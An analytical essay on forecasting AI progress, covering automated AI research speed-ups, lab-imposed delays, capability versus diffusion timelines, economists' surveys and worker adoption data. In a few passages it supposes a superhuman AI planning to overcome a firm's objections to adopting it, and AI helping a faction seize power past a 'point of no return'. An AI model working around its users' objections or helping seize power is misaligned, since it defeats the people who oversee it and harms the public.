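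Replacing the partners would take longer. Mowshowitz points out that many employees are not profitable for years, and that firms often hire for what they will need in year four or later. An accounting firm whose AI does the junior work has much less reason to train juniors, so fewer people would qualify to replace partners as they retire. Lawmakers would then have to either let AI sign or pay to train people for a job whose daily work AI already does.

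## The case that a few early adopters are enough

Auditors' licenses and hospitals' purchasing rules would matter much less if AI's largest effects came from a few organizations to which neither applies, as the AI Futures Project expects. Its forecast depends mainly on adoption by AI laboratories, governments (especially politicians and their staff), and armed forces. It expects other companies to use AI too, but most of its argument would hold even if they adopted it slowly.

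Laboratories face the fewest obstacles. They are lightly regulated, their staff are very good at using AI, and they can use a new model before anyone outside has seen it. For governments, the AI Futures Project cites a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. For armed forces, it cites $800 million of contracts that the US Defense Department signed with four AI companies in 2025, earlier than *AI 2027* had assumed. This evidence is thin, since a frequent user may only be drafting emails and a contract shows little about what soldiers do with the product. The argument therefore depends mostly on the laboratories. The AI Futures Project expects that if they built superintelligence, they could use it to overcome bureaucratic obstacles elsewhere.

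### The research loop

The loop begins when a laboratory uses its newest model to write code and run experiments for the next one. The laboratory does more research each month, so the next model arrives sooner or is better. That model then takes over more of the work. This can continue without hospitals or law firms adopting the models.

A reader who thinks a rapid intelligence explosion is likely explained the numbers behind *AI 2027* in a comment on *State of play of AI progress*, an Interconnects essay critical of the scenario. The first milestone is an AI that can do all of a research engineer's coding, and *AI 2027* expects it to make AI research five times as fast. People without AI would then need about five more years to reach the second, an AI better than people at every part of AI research. That AI would make research 25 times as fast. A fifth of the laboratory's computing power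 would run 200,000 copies of it at 40 times human speed, equivalent to eight million workers.

If people without AI would need five years to get from the first milestone to the second, a steady fivefold speed-up would cut that to one year. If the speed-up instead grew from 5 to 25 along the way, by the same percentage for each unit of progress, the work would take about six months. The commenter expected a speed-up of only about three at the first milestone, which would lengthen this to about eight months. The five-year estimate matters more, because if people without AI would need 20 years, the work would take two years even with the speed-up growing from 5 to 25.

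Whether the loop of AI speeding up AI research keeps accelerating depends on how quickly that research gets harder. Suppose each new model doubles the speed of research, and the first took 12 months to build. If each model needs 1.5 times as much research as the one before, the next two take nine months and just under seven. If each needs three times as much, they take 18 and 27 months. AI can therefore speed up research a great deal without causing an explosion. The AI Futures Project does not expect a sudden jump, but it points out that continuous progress can still be dangerously fast.

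The loop needs inputs from the rest of the economy, including chips, electricity and money. Laboratories raise part of the money by selling AI, so their products have to spread widely enough to bring in revenue and investment. That could happen long before AI changes how most organizations work.

### Decisive events before faster growth

In 2020, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, argued more broadly that economic growth is a poor guide to when AI will matter most. Some forecasters at the time dated AI's arrival by growth, for example by the first year in which the world economy doubles. Kokotajlo cared more about the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. Advances in AI would cause both the rapid growth and the point of no return, but the two might require different AI abilities and follow those advances after different delays.

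AI might help a political faction seize power before it transforms the economy. To replace millions of workers, AI has to be cheaper than they are, but a faction might need only one brilliant adviser and could pay a million dollars a day for it. Growth also requires new products, robots and factories, while a seizure of power might not. Hernán Cortés, for example, conquered Mexico in about two years. Rival powers might also keep their best AI secret, so that it never reached the market.

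Kokotajlo's main historical example is European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, but world economic growth did not pick up much until around 1850. This shows that a decisive shift in power can come before faster growth. It is much weaker evidence that the shift can be fast, since European expansion took centuries and Cortés had help from many thousands of local allies and a smallpox epidemic. Kokotajlo called his own arguments inconclusive and accepted that the point of no return might come years after growth sped up.

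If he is right, weak growth in 2026 should reassure us little, but it doesn't support his view either, so forecasters have to look at what is happening inside the laboratories.

In an extreme version, which the research group Forethought calls a "silent intelligence explosion", AI has only modest effects until a breakthrough sets off rapid improvement, and superintelligence arrives in a world much like today's. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) compares this with a "turbocharged economy", in which AI first drives growth, speeds up research in many fields and puts large numbers of people out of work. In a third scenario, AI first changes how people find information and make decisions.

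Forethought doubts that the silent scenario deserves as much attention as it gets. Technologies rarely improve in one large jump, so AI should be good enough to change a lot before it reaches AGI, and people can adopt a technology quickly once it works well. Whether AGI comes before or after those changes also affects how to prepare. In the silent scenario, Forethought considers it especially important to prepare to automate safety research, and thinks preparing for a coordinated slowdown may also be worth trying. Preparation for AI's other effects could mostly wait until superintelligent AI could help.

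An explosion that began now would go unnoticed only in the economic statistics. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that calls for new restrictions on AI development were building in Washington by the end of November.

### How much faster laboratories have become

Code is the easiest part of the work to count. According to *When AI builds itself*, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day into the company's shared software in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The rise began in 2025, when Anthropic's model Claude started running code as well as suggesting it, and sped up in 2026 as models worked alone for longer. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude writes more than 80% of the code Anthropic merges.

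Anthropic adds that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity but not quality. Thomas Kwa argued in a July note for METR that, under standard economic assumptions, the figure still implies that coding agents more than double what an individual researcher gets done.

Anthropic also tests its models on research tasks. In one recurring test, a model has to make training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made the code roughly three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. On the hardest and vaguest coding tasks, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. These are large gains on particular tasks, but research also involves deciding what to try and waiting for experiments to finish.

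Surveys cover the whole job but rely on people's guesses. In a survey from May, METR (2026) found that the median respondent thought AI had made their work about 3 times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR gave tentative reasons to think even these answers were too high. It had also criticized a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, partly for its sample size and question framing.

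According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a literal fourfold gain means that AI helps the company as much as if every technical employee could do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. The post describes this as very unlikely.

The most thorough study so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, a small team interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the main calculation. Using an index that combines results from many benchmarks, METR's team found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95%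 confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Other ways of analyzing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI's help alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate under the 1.9 estimate, or about 1.3 times under the 1.4 estimate. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. However, part of the change may have begun earlier. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of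 AI ability and attributed it to reasoning models, which first appeared in 2024. METR's baseline includes months before and after these models arrived, so it may understate how fast Anthropic was already moving by October 2025.

Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic told the public in August only that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. In the private version of the same report, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just below a twofold speedup and said the true figure could plausibly be higher.

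A doubling is far short of the fivefold and 25-fold speed-ups in *AI 2027*, but it is good evidence that the loop has started in at least one laboratory. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

### Computing power and messy research

In his Interconnects essay, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert doubts that the loop can go much further. Laboratories are short of computing power and spend most of it on improvements they already expect to work, so he thinks they are unlikely to give automated researchers billions of dollars' worth of it. More researchers can propose more experiments, but running them still requires chips.

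Lambert also describes AI research as messy. Researchers look through data, build intuitions and act on hunches. While training a model called Tülu 3, he and his colleagues found that a small set of examples meant to teach it to follow instructions also improved its mathematics. Lambert calls this a lucky discovery, and doubts that an AI trained to raise a score would make many like it.

The commenter replied that *AI 2027* already allows for much of this. It predicts only a 25-fold speed-up from the equivalent of eight million researchers, thousands of times as many as a laboratory employs, so it assumes that most of the extra labor is wasted. It also applies that figure only to AI that outperforms people at the whole job, including the messy parts. This is a fair answer about the size of the speed-up, but it does not show that getting from an excellent AI programmer to such an AI would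 take only five years of human research, which is what Lambert doubts.

Lambert predicted much progress but no obvious acceleration. METR's estimate counts against that prediction and suggests that research can speed up without an equal rise in computing power. It is weak evidence about a 25-fold speed-up, because a chip shortage that hardly matters when research moves at twice the old pace could be severe at ten times the old pace.

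### Practice outside the data center

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) grants that AI may soon automate AI research but denies that superintelligence in other fields would quickly follow. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it. Reed argues that an AI confined to a data center would keep improving on tests while its real skills outside programming fell behind.

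Reed argues that AI is good at programming partly because the internet contains an enormous amount of code, which is the work itself. For most other jobs, the internet contains only descriptions of the work and advice about it. Training an AI on these is like teaching it chess from commentary without showing it a game. Companies now fill these gaps in the training data one at a time. Reed cites an account in which an engineer spends a week building a training exercise to fix a single failure.

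The usual reply is that better AI will learn from less data, as people do. Reed answers that this does not help when no relevant data exists. For example, nobody has published a step-by-step record of how to negotiate with a militia.

A laboratory could also simulate the missing experience, but it would need a way to tell whether the AI was really improving. On SWE-Bench, a test based on real software problems, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. Markets are even harder to simulate, because it may be impossible to know what customers want until someone offers them a product.

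A third reply is that automated researchers could invent a method of learning on the job, and the AI could then learn everything else once deployed. Reed doubts that the researchers could identify the best method without a wide range of real problems to test it on. This is his least convincing answer, because a laboratory could test each method on hundreds of unfamiliar games, programs and scientific datasets that it had kept out of training. Such tests would be imperfect, but Reed's conclusion holds only if they are almost useless.

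Even if Reed is right, a few adopters might supply the practice that AI needs. He mentions that Ukraine is already using its valuable data as leverage. An army that shared its records of drone strikes with one laboratory could teach a model a lot about drone warfare, even if most businesses hardly used AI. AI needs even less outside help to attack computer systems, since such attacks take place largely in code. Reed's argument is therefore much stronger against the idea that AI will master everything at once than against the idea that it could give someone a decisive advantage in a few fields.

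It also gives laboratories a reason to seek wider adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's impact comes from deployment, and Reed adds that much of its future ability will come from deployment too. He suggests that laboratories may enter industries themselves, one after another, to get the experience their models lack.

### Delays that laboratories choose

Laboratories have adoption lags too, and in 2026 they deliberately lengthened some of them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, separates research, staff use and public release. OpenAI now requires a review before a model moves from each stage to the next.

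OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on tasks for long periods. When a limited group of employees used it, the model failed in new ways that the company's tests had not caught. OpenAI suspended access and used the failures to design better tests. This supports Reed's point that use reveals things that tests miss, although here a small group inside one company was enough to find them.

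In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on the company's latest models intended for release. It added that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes that the law should make laboratories wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, which The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes partly to competitive pressure. Safety and security researchers can use the new model during the wait, according to Parekh's *AI* (2026).

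Waiting to use a new model slows research less than it might seem to, because researchers can keep using the previous one. Suppose a laboratory finishes a new model every 180 days, and that research goes twice as fast with the old model as it would without AI, and three times as fast with the new one.

| Wait before the new model can help | Research lost in 180 days | Most models that can build on one another in a year |
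|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 3% | 26 |
| 60 days | 11% | 6 |
| 90 days | 17% | 4 |

The last column ignores the time needed to train each model, so the true limits are lower. At today's pace, even a 90-day wait would slow research only modestly. But if the loop sped up until a new model was ready every few weeks, a 90-day wait would limit it to four generations a year, while a 14-day wait would hardly slow it. Either rule would need a clear definition of a "much stronger" model, or a laboratory could avoid the wait by making many small improvements.

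Anthropic has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei calls this a substantial delay in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. On the assumptions in the table, a laboratory that waited 90 days would lose about a month to a rival with each new model, and would lose a three-month lead in a year and a half. Few companies will accept that for long unless their competitors have to wait too.

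## Forecasting capability and diffusion separately

Forecasts of very fast AI progress and slow economic change can both be right, because a laboratory can speed up its own research for years while most offices carry on much as before. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) give the example of an AI researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labor until 2045. The two may not disagree, because the researcher is forecasting capability and the economist is forecasting impact. Each would have to make both forecasts to show whether they disagree.

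### Alexander's estimates

Scott Alexander forecast capability and diffusion separately on Astral Codex Ten in June 2026. He also estimated a "superhuman gap", the time from AGI to AI that is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields.

| | 25% chance | 50% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives | by 2027 | by 2034 | by 2045 |
| Diffusion gap | under 3 years | under 10 years | no estimate |
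| Superhuman gap | under 1 year | under 4 years | under 10 years |

Alexander thinks AI is already clever enough for most knowledge work, since it can answer questions in quantum physics. Its remaining weaknesses are that it gets confused, takes little initiative, misreads its situation and makes things up. If METR's trend continues, AI would overcome them near the early end of his range. He includes later dates in case computing power runs short around 2028, today's methods reach some limit, or he is "fundamentally wrong about everything".

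The diffusion gap is the time it takes to release AGI, get it past regulators and adapt it to particular jobs. Alexander starts from the personal computer, which he says took about 20 years after becoming invaluable for most jobs to be used in most of them. AI has spread faster so far, and AI companies' revenue has grown faster than computer companies' did at the same stage, so he halves the figure to ten years. AI that can install itself could shorten the gap. Regulation accounts for much of the chance that the gap lasts more than three years and almost all of the chance that it lasts more than ten.

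Computer adoption is measured by a looser standard than the diffusion gap. A job counts as using a computer if the worker has one on the desk, whereas the gap ends only when AI does half of all knowledge work, which is closer to measuring how intensively a technology is used than how widely. Computers reached most desks long before they did half of anyone's work, so ten years may be too short for AI that spreads like an ordinary tool. AGI might spread faster because, by definition, it could do the whole job, which a computer could not.

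### The chance that AI does half of knowledge work

If AGI arrives by the end of 2027 and the gap is under three years, AI will be doing half of knowledge work by the end of 2030. Alexander gives each of these conditions a 25% chance. If the length of the gap does not depend on when AGI arrives, the chance of reaching that level by the end of 2030 is therefore at least 1/16 (about 6%). Combining Alexander's two 50% estimates in the same way gives a chance of at least 1/4 by the end of 2044.

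These are minimums because they leave out other ways of meeting the same deadline. AGI could arrive in 2029 and take over half of knowledge work within a year, for example, which the 1/16 does not include. Alexander does not say how his probabilities are distributed between the dates he gives. Spreading them evenly raises the chance for 2030 to about 8%. For 2044, the same assumption gives:

| When AGI arrives | Chance | Years left before the end of 2044 | Chance that the gap is short enough | Chance of both |
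|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2027 | 25% | 17 or more | at least 50% | at least 12.5% |
| 2028 to 2034 | 25% | 10 to 17 | at least 50% | at least 12.5% |
| 2035 to 2044 | 23% | 0 to 10 | about 30% | about 7% |

The total is at least 32%. It could be higher because some gaps of more than ten years would still end in time if AGI came early, but Alexander gives no estimate for those.

Medians, unlike averages, generally cannot be added, so adding the median gap of ten years to the median AGI date of 2034 does not give the median date for AI doing half of knowledge work. For that date to be 2044 on these numbers, about 86% of gaps, instead of 50%, would have to be short enough in the first two rows of the table. For example, if two delays are each equally likely to last 2, 10 or 40 years, each has a median of 10. But only four of the nine possible combinations total 20 years or less, because a single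 40-year delay pushes the total past 20, and the median total is 42 years.

Alexander's most likely scenario is earlier than 2044, with AGI arriving in 2031 and AI doing more than half of jobs by the late 2030s. This is consistent with his other estimates because the most likely scenario can still have a probability below 50%. If the probabilities are spread evenly, the chance that AI does half of knowledge work by the end of 2038 is about 24%.

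### If early AGI also spreads faster

The calculation treats the AGI date and the diffusion gap as independent, which they probably are not. AGI is most likely to arrive early if AI speeds up AI research, and the same speed-up could soon produce AI that is very good at getting itself adopted. Early AGI would then tend to be followed by a short gap.

Adoption may also be faster if AGI arrives later, because firms that already use weaker AI will have done much of the preparation. By 2045 they would have had two decades for it. If AGI arrived in 2027, few firms would be prepared, there would not be enough chips, and regulators would have barely started.

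The first column below gives a range of possible links between capability and diffusion. A reader who agrees with Alexander about AGI can use the middle column. Daniel Kokotajlo told Patel in November 2026 that AI companies are slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, and a reader who shares that view might prefer the last column.

| Chance of a gap under 3 years if AGI arrives by 2027 | Minimum chance for 2030 if AGI by 2027 is 25% likely | Minimum chance for 2030 if AGI by 2027 is 50% likely |
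|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.5% | 5% |
| 25% (independent) | 6% | 12.5% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 25% |
| 100% | 25% | 50% |

The middle column ranges from 2.5% to 25%, even though the forecast for AGI's arrival stays the same. If Alexander's overall estimates are fixed, a higher chance of fast adoption after early AGI also means a lower chance after late AGI. If half of the early cases have a gap under three years, only about 17% of the late cases can. In the extreme case, where an earlier AGI date always means a shorter gap, Alexander's estimates for the date and the gap can be added at each percentile. This would give a 25% chance of AI doing half of knowledge work by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2044.

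For all his dates, Alexander assumes no catastrophe, such as a nuclear war, and no international pause in AI research. The second assumption matters a lot, because he gives a 40% chance that the United States and China will agree on a well-designed pause before people lose the ability to stop AI. He thinks a good pause could provide 20 to 50 extra years. If such a pause were equally likely on every path and always came before AI did half of knowledge work, the minimum for 2044 would fall from 25% to 15%.

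### Superhuman AI before human-level AI has spread

The superhuman gap and the diffusion gap both start at AGI, so a forecaster can compare them without knowing when AGI will arrive. Alexander's median is four years for the superhuman gap and ten for the diffusion gap. If AGI arrived in 2031 and both gaps matched these medians, superhuman AI would arrive in 2035, and people would still do more than half of knowledge work until 2041.

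Even with a shorter median, superhuman AI may not come first. If the two gaps are independent and the probabilities are spread evenly within each range, it comes first between 59% and 72% of the time. The exact figure depends on cases in which both gaps last more than ten years. Alexander's claim that superhuman AI comes first "in most timelines" is therefore right on his numbers, but the opposite order occurs 28% to 41% of the time.

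Alexander forecasts a short superhuman gap because he expects the last step to be smaller than the earlier ones. In many fields AI went from worse than a child to expert level in a few years, and in chess and Go it took only a few more years to go from beating some professionals to beating everyone. But both games have clear winners, and an AI can practice by playing against itself. Alexander accepts that passing the best humans may be harder for AI than catching up with them, because there is less to learn from at the top. AI might also handle most of a problem brilliantly and then make an idiotic mistake that ruins the rest.

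If superhuman AI does come first, a long diffusion gap could end abruptly. A law firm that had spent four years debating whether to adopt AGI would then have access to a much better system, which might also plan how to overcome the firm's objections. Alexander declined to give a 75% estimate for the diffusion gap because he thinks other changes will have made the idea of diffusion obsolete by then. A forecaster who extrapolates a logistic curve from the first few years after AGI would miss this, since the technology would have changed partway along the curve.

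### How other forecasters treat adoption

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" is probably the best-known forecast that leaves adoption out. It estimated when developers would be able to afford as much computing power as a transformative AI might need, using the human brain as a guide. Cotra counted an AI as transformative if it would speed up economic growth about tenfold when used everywhere it was profitable. Such an AI would qualify as soon as it existed, even if governments banned its use.

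Sarma and colleagues put the report's original median at around 2050 and say that newer data in models of this kind point to around 2030. Anyone who reads either date as the start of explosive growth assumes a diffusion gap of zero. The definition still partly depends on adoption, however, because whether a use of AI is profitable depends on the cost of reorganizing around it. If a hospital would need ten years to rebuild its procedures before AI paid off, it is unclear whether using AI there counts as profitable now.

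Cotra has since discussed a milestone that is harder to reach with software alone, AI that can sustain itself without people. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra thought this more likely than not within ten years. The journalist Timothy B. Lee gave it less than a 10% chance within 20 years and had a median of 50 years. Self-sufficient AI would need power stations, chip factories and robots to repair them, so a great deal would have to be built first. But it could exist while most law firms still worked as they do now.

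Epoch AI's 2025 GATE model includes part of the delay. It combines a forecast of AI progress with a model of the whole economy, in which investment in AI leads to automation and the extra output pays for more investment. It also includes adjustment costs, which make investment more expensive when it happens quickly. For example, if building x data centers in a year cost x + 0.1x², building ten in one year would cost 20, but building five a year for two years would cost only 15, so an investor would have a reason to wait. Adjustment costs are a sensible way to describe a shortage of electricians or chips, but a much less natural way to describe a rule that only a licensed accountant may sign an audit, because spending more money doesn't make the rule go away faster.

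Ege Erdil, who led the work on GATE and is now at Google DeepMind, has also based his arguments on AI's economic impact, such as revenue, instead of on test scores. Economic impact is usually what forecasters care about. But revenue depends on both what AI can do and how much people use it, so the trend cannot show which of the two is limiting it. Forecasts based on revenue are also sensitive to the assumed growth rate. If AI earned 0.5% as much as all workers and its revenue doubled every year, it would reach 50% in under seven years, but at 40% growth a year it would take almost fourteen. Revenue could also understate AI's role, since a model might do a lot of work for little money.

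Erdil's timelines have become much shorter. The *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* gives his earlier median for American economic growth above 5% a year as 2055 to 2060. In Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, he and Matthew Barnett agreed that his timelines were about three times as long as Barnett's. In an earlier interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he expected automating everything people can do remotely to take about another 30 years. His median for full automation is now 2040. These milestones differ, but it is hard to imagine full automation with growth still below 5%, so his timelines have probably shortened by at least 15 years.

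"Full automation" could mean either that AI can do every job or that it is doing them. If Erdil means that it is doing them, his median leaves only 14 years for both capability and diffusion, which is faster than many readers would expect from someone known for long timelines. If he means only that it can, the economic change could come well after 2040. His predictions for 2027 are easier to interpret because they are about capability and don't depend on adoption. He expects AI that can beat any video game sold on the online store Steam and robots that can fold laundry at about human speed.

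Dario Amodei's best-known dates are for capability too. Sarma and colleagues report that at Davos in January 2026 he predicted that models would perform at the level of Nobel laureates in several fields within one to two years. Suppose such a model could also do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and arrived at the start of 2028. Alexander's estimates of the diffusion gap would then imply only a 25% chance that AI would be doing half of that work by the start of 2031, and a 50% chance by 2038.

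### What economists expect

Surveys can separate forecasts of capability from forecasts of diffusion by asking people to suppose that AI reaches a certain level and then predict what would follow. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) used this method with 69 economists, 52 people working in AI companies or AI policy, 38 forecasters with excellent records, and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026.

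Respondents gave probabilities for three levels of AI in 2030. With slow progress, AI could do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. With moderate progress, it could do almost all of those that take five days. With rapid progress, it would be better than people at most mental and physical tasks, and could do research in days that now takes years. According to the instructions, these were levels of capability, and regulation or social norms could delay their use. An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a person.

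On average, the economists gave a 39% chance to slow progress, 47% to moderate and 14% to rapid. Yet their median forecast for annual growth was 2.5% for both the late 2020s and the late 2040s, close to the recent rate. The reason they cited most often was that technologies spread unevenly and late, and many mentioned electricity, cars and personal computers.

Even when they assumed rapid progress, the economists' median forecast for annual growth in the late 2040s was only 3.5%, compared with 4% for the expert forecasters and 5.3% for the people who work on AI. An extra percentage point of growth would make the American economy about 25% larger by 2050, but it is far less than the tenfold acceleration in Cotra's definition. The economists were also much less certain in this scenario, with a typical range of 1% to 7%.

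Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed more about how highly capable AI would affect the economy than about how soon it would arrive. They could separate the two because a forecast of overall growth depends on both the probability of each scenario and the growth expected in it. In a simple case with two scenarios, rapid progress and everything else, a respondent's overall forecast should roughly equal the average of their growth forecasts for the two, weighted by the probability they give each.

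| | Chance of rapid progress | Growth if rapid | Growth otherwise | Overall forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economist A | 10% | 3% | 2% | 2.1% |
| Economist B | 30% | 3% | 2% | 2.3% |
| Economist C | 10% | 8% | 2% | 2.6% |

A and B disagree about AI's progress, but this hardly affects their forecasts. A and C agree about progress, but their forecasts differ more because they disagree about its effects. If most of the disagreement in a survey is like that between A and C, better evidence about AI's abilities will not resolve it.

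The economist Tom Cunningham had argued the opposite, that forecasters mostly share the same economic logic and differ over whether very capable AI will arrive. The survey is good evidence against this, but it isn't conclusive, because its scenarios describe AI in 2030 while its longest forecasts run to 2050. Two economists who both assume rapid progress until 2030 may still disagree about whether AI later becomes vastly superhuman, and the survey would count this as a disagreement about economics. Only about 3% of the experts invited completed the survey, which took eight hours on average. They answered before AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, so some of them may now give rapid progress a higher chance.

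### How to word a forecasting question

Small changes in wording can move a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median forecast was 2047 for AI that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2116 for AI that could do every occupation. The instructions for both questions were to consider feasibility, not adoption, so the 69-year difference reflects how people respond to the words "task" and "occupation". Sarma and colleagues suggest at one point that the second date is later because it includes economic deployment, but using the difference to estimate the diffusion gap would be badly misleading.

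Readers can also confuse the two timelines after a forecaster has separated them. In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, one reader took the 25% chance of AGI by 2027 to mean that employment in knowledge work should collapse by the end of that year, and offered a bet at 3 to 1, the fair odds for a 25% chance. Another reader pointed out that Alexander's two estimates together implied only a 1/16 chance of AI doing half of knowledge work by 2030, which makes the fair odds 15 to 1.

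A question that invites this confusion might read:

> Will AGI replace half of knowledge workers by 2030?

Someone might answer "no" because they expect AI to be too weak, firms to be too slow to adopt it, or firms to keep their staff and produce more. Suppose 100 analysts write 100 reports a month, and AI then lets the same analysts issue 1,000. AI may be doing 90% of the work without having replaced anyone. The question also doesn't define AGI. In the same comments, one reader thought Anthropic's model Fable already qualified, and another replied that it still got stuck in loops and wrote nonsense.

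A repaired version asks only about capability:

> By December 31, 2030, will an AI system match or beat the typical experienced worker, at no greater cost, on month-long assignments from at least 90 of 100 listed knowledge-work occupations? An independent organization will choose the assignments, and graders will not know whether a person or an AI did the work. The answer does not depend on whether any employer uses the system.

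A second question could then be how many years after that test AI will be doing half of the work, measured by the hours people spent on each task in 2026. The list of tasks needs to be fixed in advance because new jobs will appear in the meantime, and forecasters have to know whether those count. A third question could cover employment, but it would need a way to distinguish AI's effect from that of an ordinary recession. One of Alexander's readers suggested looking for unemployment and productivity rising together.

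Asking a panel to decide the answer later can cause a different problem, because forecasters then predict the panel's judgment rather than the world. A forecaster who is certain that 25% of a future panel will call AI progress rapid, and that the rest will call it moderate, should answer 25% to a question about the panel's votes. But the same forecaster sees no chance that the panel as a whole will choose "rapid". According to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its report on a survey of AI experts after critics found an error of this kind.

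Capability questions can be answered sooner than diffusion questions. In a 2025 survey that Sarma and colleagues describe, a quarter of the experts gave at least an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and another quarter gave 30% or less. AI solved one in 2026. Nobody can score forecasts of the diffusion gap until AGI exists, so for now those forecasts rest on weaker evidence, mainly the history of other technologies and the spread of less capable AI.

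Separate forecasts also make it easier to decide which forecast a piece of news should change. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* argues that regulation and entrenched interests can slow adoption without being evidence that AGI is far away, as long as they don't slow AI development itself. Inertia is harder to interpret, because it may mean that AI is still too inflexible to fit in the way a new employee would, and that would be a reason to expect AGI later too.

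## How fast AI is being adopted

One of the best records of how fast Americans are adopting generative AI is a survey that Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming have run every quarter since August 2024. Narayanan and Kapoor took their figures from the first wave, which found that 40% of adults used generative AI and that workers used it for 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours.

### What workers report

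*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) describes an online survey of about 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 in each wave. A commercial survey company invites them from a panel of about 15 million people so that the sample resembles the population in age, sex, education, income and region. Those with jobs answer the question "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" and a similar one about life outside work. The survey's results are close to official figures for hours, earnings and working from home, and its estimate of ChatGPT use is close to one from a survey that recruited people by address, including some without internet access. These comparisons matter because an online panel could easily contain too many people who like technology.

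Esposito and Zhang, using the same data, report that 33% of employed adults used generative AI for their job in mid-2024 and 45% did by the second quarter of 2026. Use outside work is higher, at 54.8% of adults, up from 45.9% a year earlier (Bick, Blandin and Deming, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Outside of Work*). These questions count any amount of use, but Poleg, a writer who charts the survey, reports that nearly four in ten workers had used generative AI for work in the past week.

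Small differences between published adoption figures mean little. *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) reported that 54.6% of adults used generative AI for any purpose, ten percentage points more than a year before. That implies about 44.6% in 2024, nearly five points above the 40% that the same researchers first published for that year.

From the same survey, Bick, Blandin and Deming estimate in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* that AI saved 1.6% of all work hours in early 2025 and 2.2% in early 2026. The 2026 figure is about 52 minutes in a 40-hour week averaged over all workers, or roughly two hours for each person who uses AI at work. Both figures rely on workers' own estimates. They also measure time saved, while the first wave's 0.5% to 3.5% measures time spent using AI, so the 2.2% can't be read as an update to that range.

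The total work time saved by AI grew by about a third in a year, while the number of people using AI at work grew by about 19% a year. Time saved per user therefore grew by only about 12% a year. If the total kept growing by a third each year, AI would save a fifth of work hours in late 2033.

Since August 2025 the survey has also covered specific tasks. Each worker sees the ten most important tasks for their occupation, selects the ones they do, and then selects those for which they use AI. Bick and colleagues call the result "widespread but shallow". In four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers use AI, but only one occupation in six exceeds 70%, and no task does. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), a summary of the findings, adds that at least half of workers use AI for less than 3% of tasks. Many people therefore don't use AI for tasks that a colleague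 with the same job uses it for.

### Counting from GPT-2 or from ChatGPT

Esposito and Zhang compare these figures with official surveys in which Americans said whether they used a computer or the internet at work. They measure each technology's adoption from its first usable product, which for AI is GPT-2. They also date the product that set the mass-market standard, such as the IBM PC or ChatGPT.

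| Technology | Share of workers using it at work | Years since first usable product | Years since mass-market standard | Years from 10% to 90% at the observed pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal computer | 46% in 1993 | 16 (from 1977) | 12 (from 1981) | 42 |
| Internet | 42% in 2001 | 6 (from 1995) | no separate date | 13 |
| Generative AI | 45% in 2026 | 7 (from 2019) | 3.5 (from 2022) | 15 |

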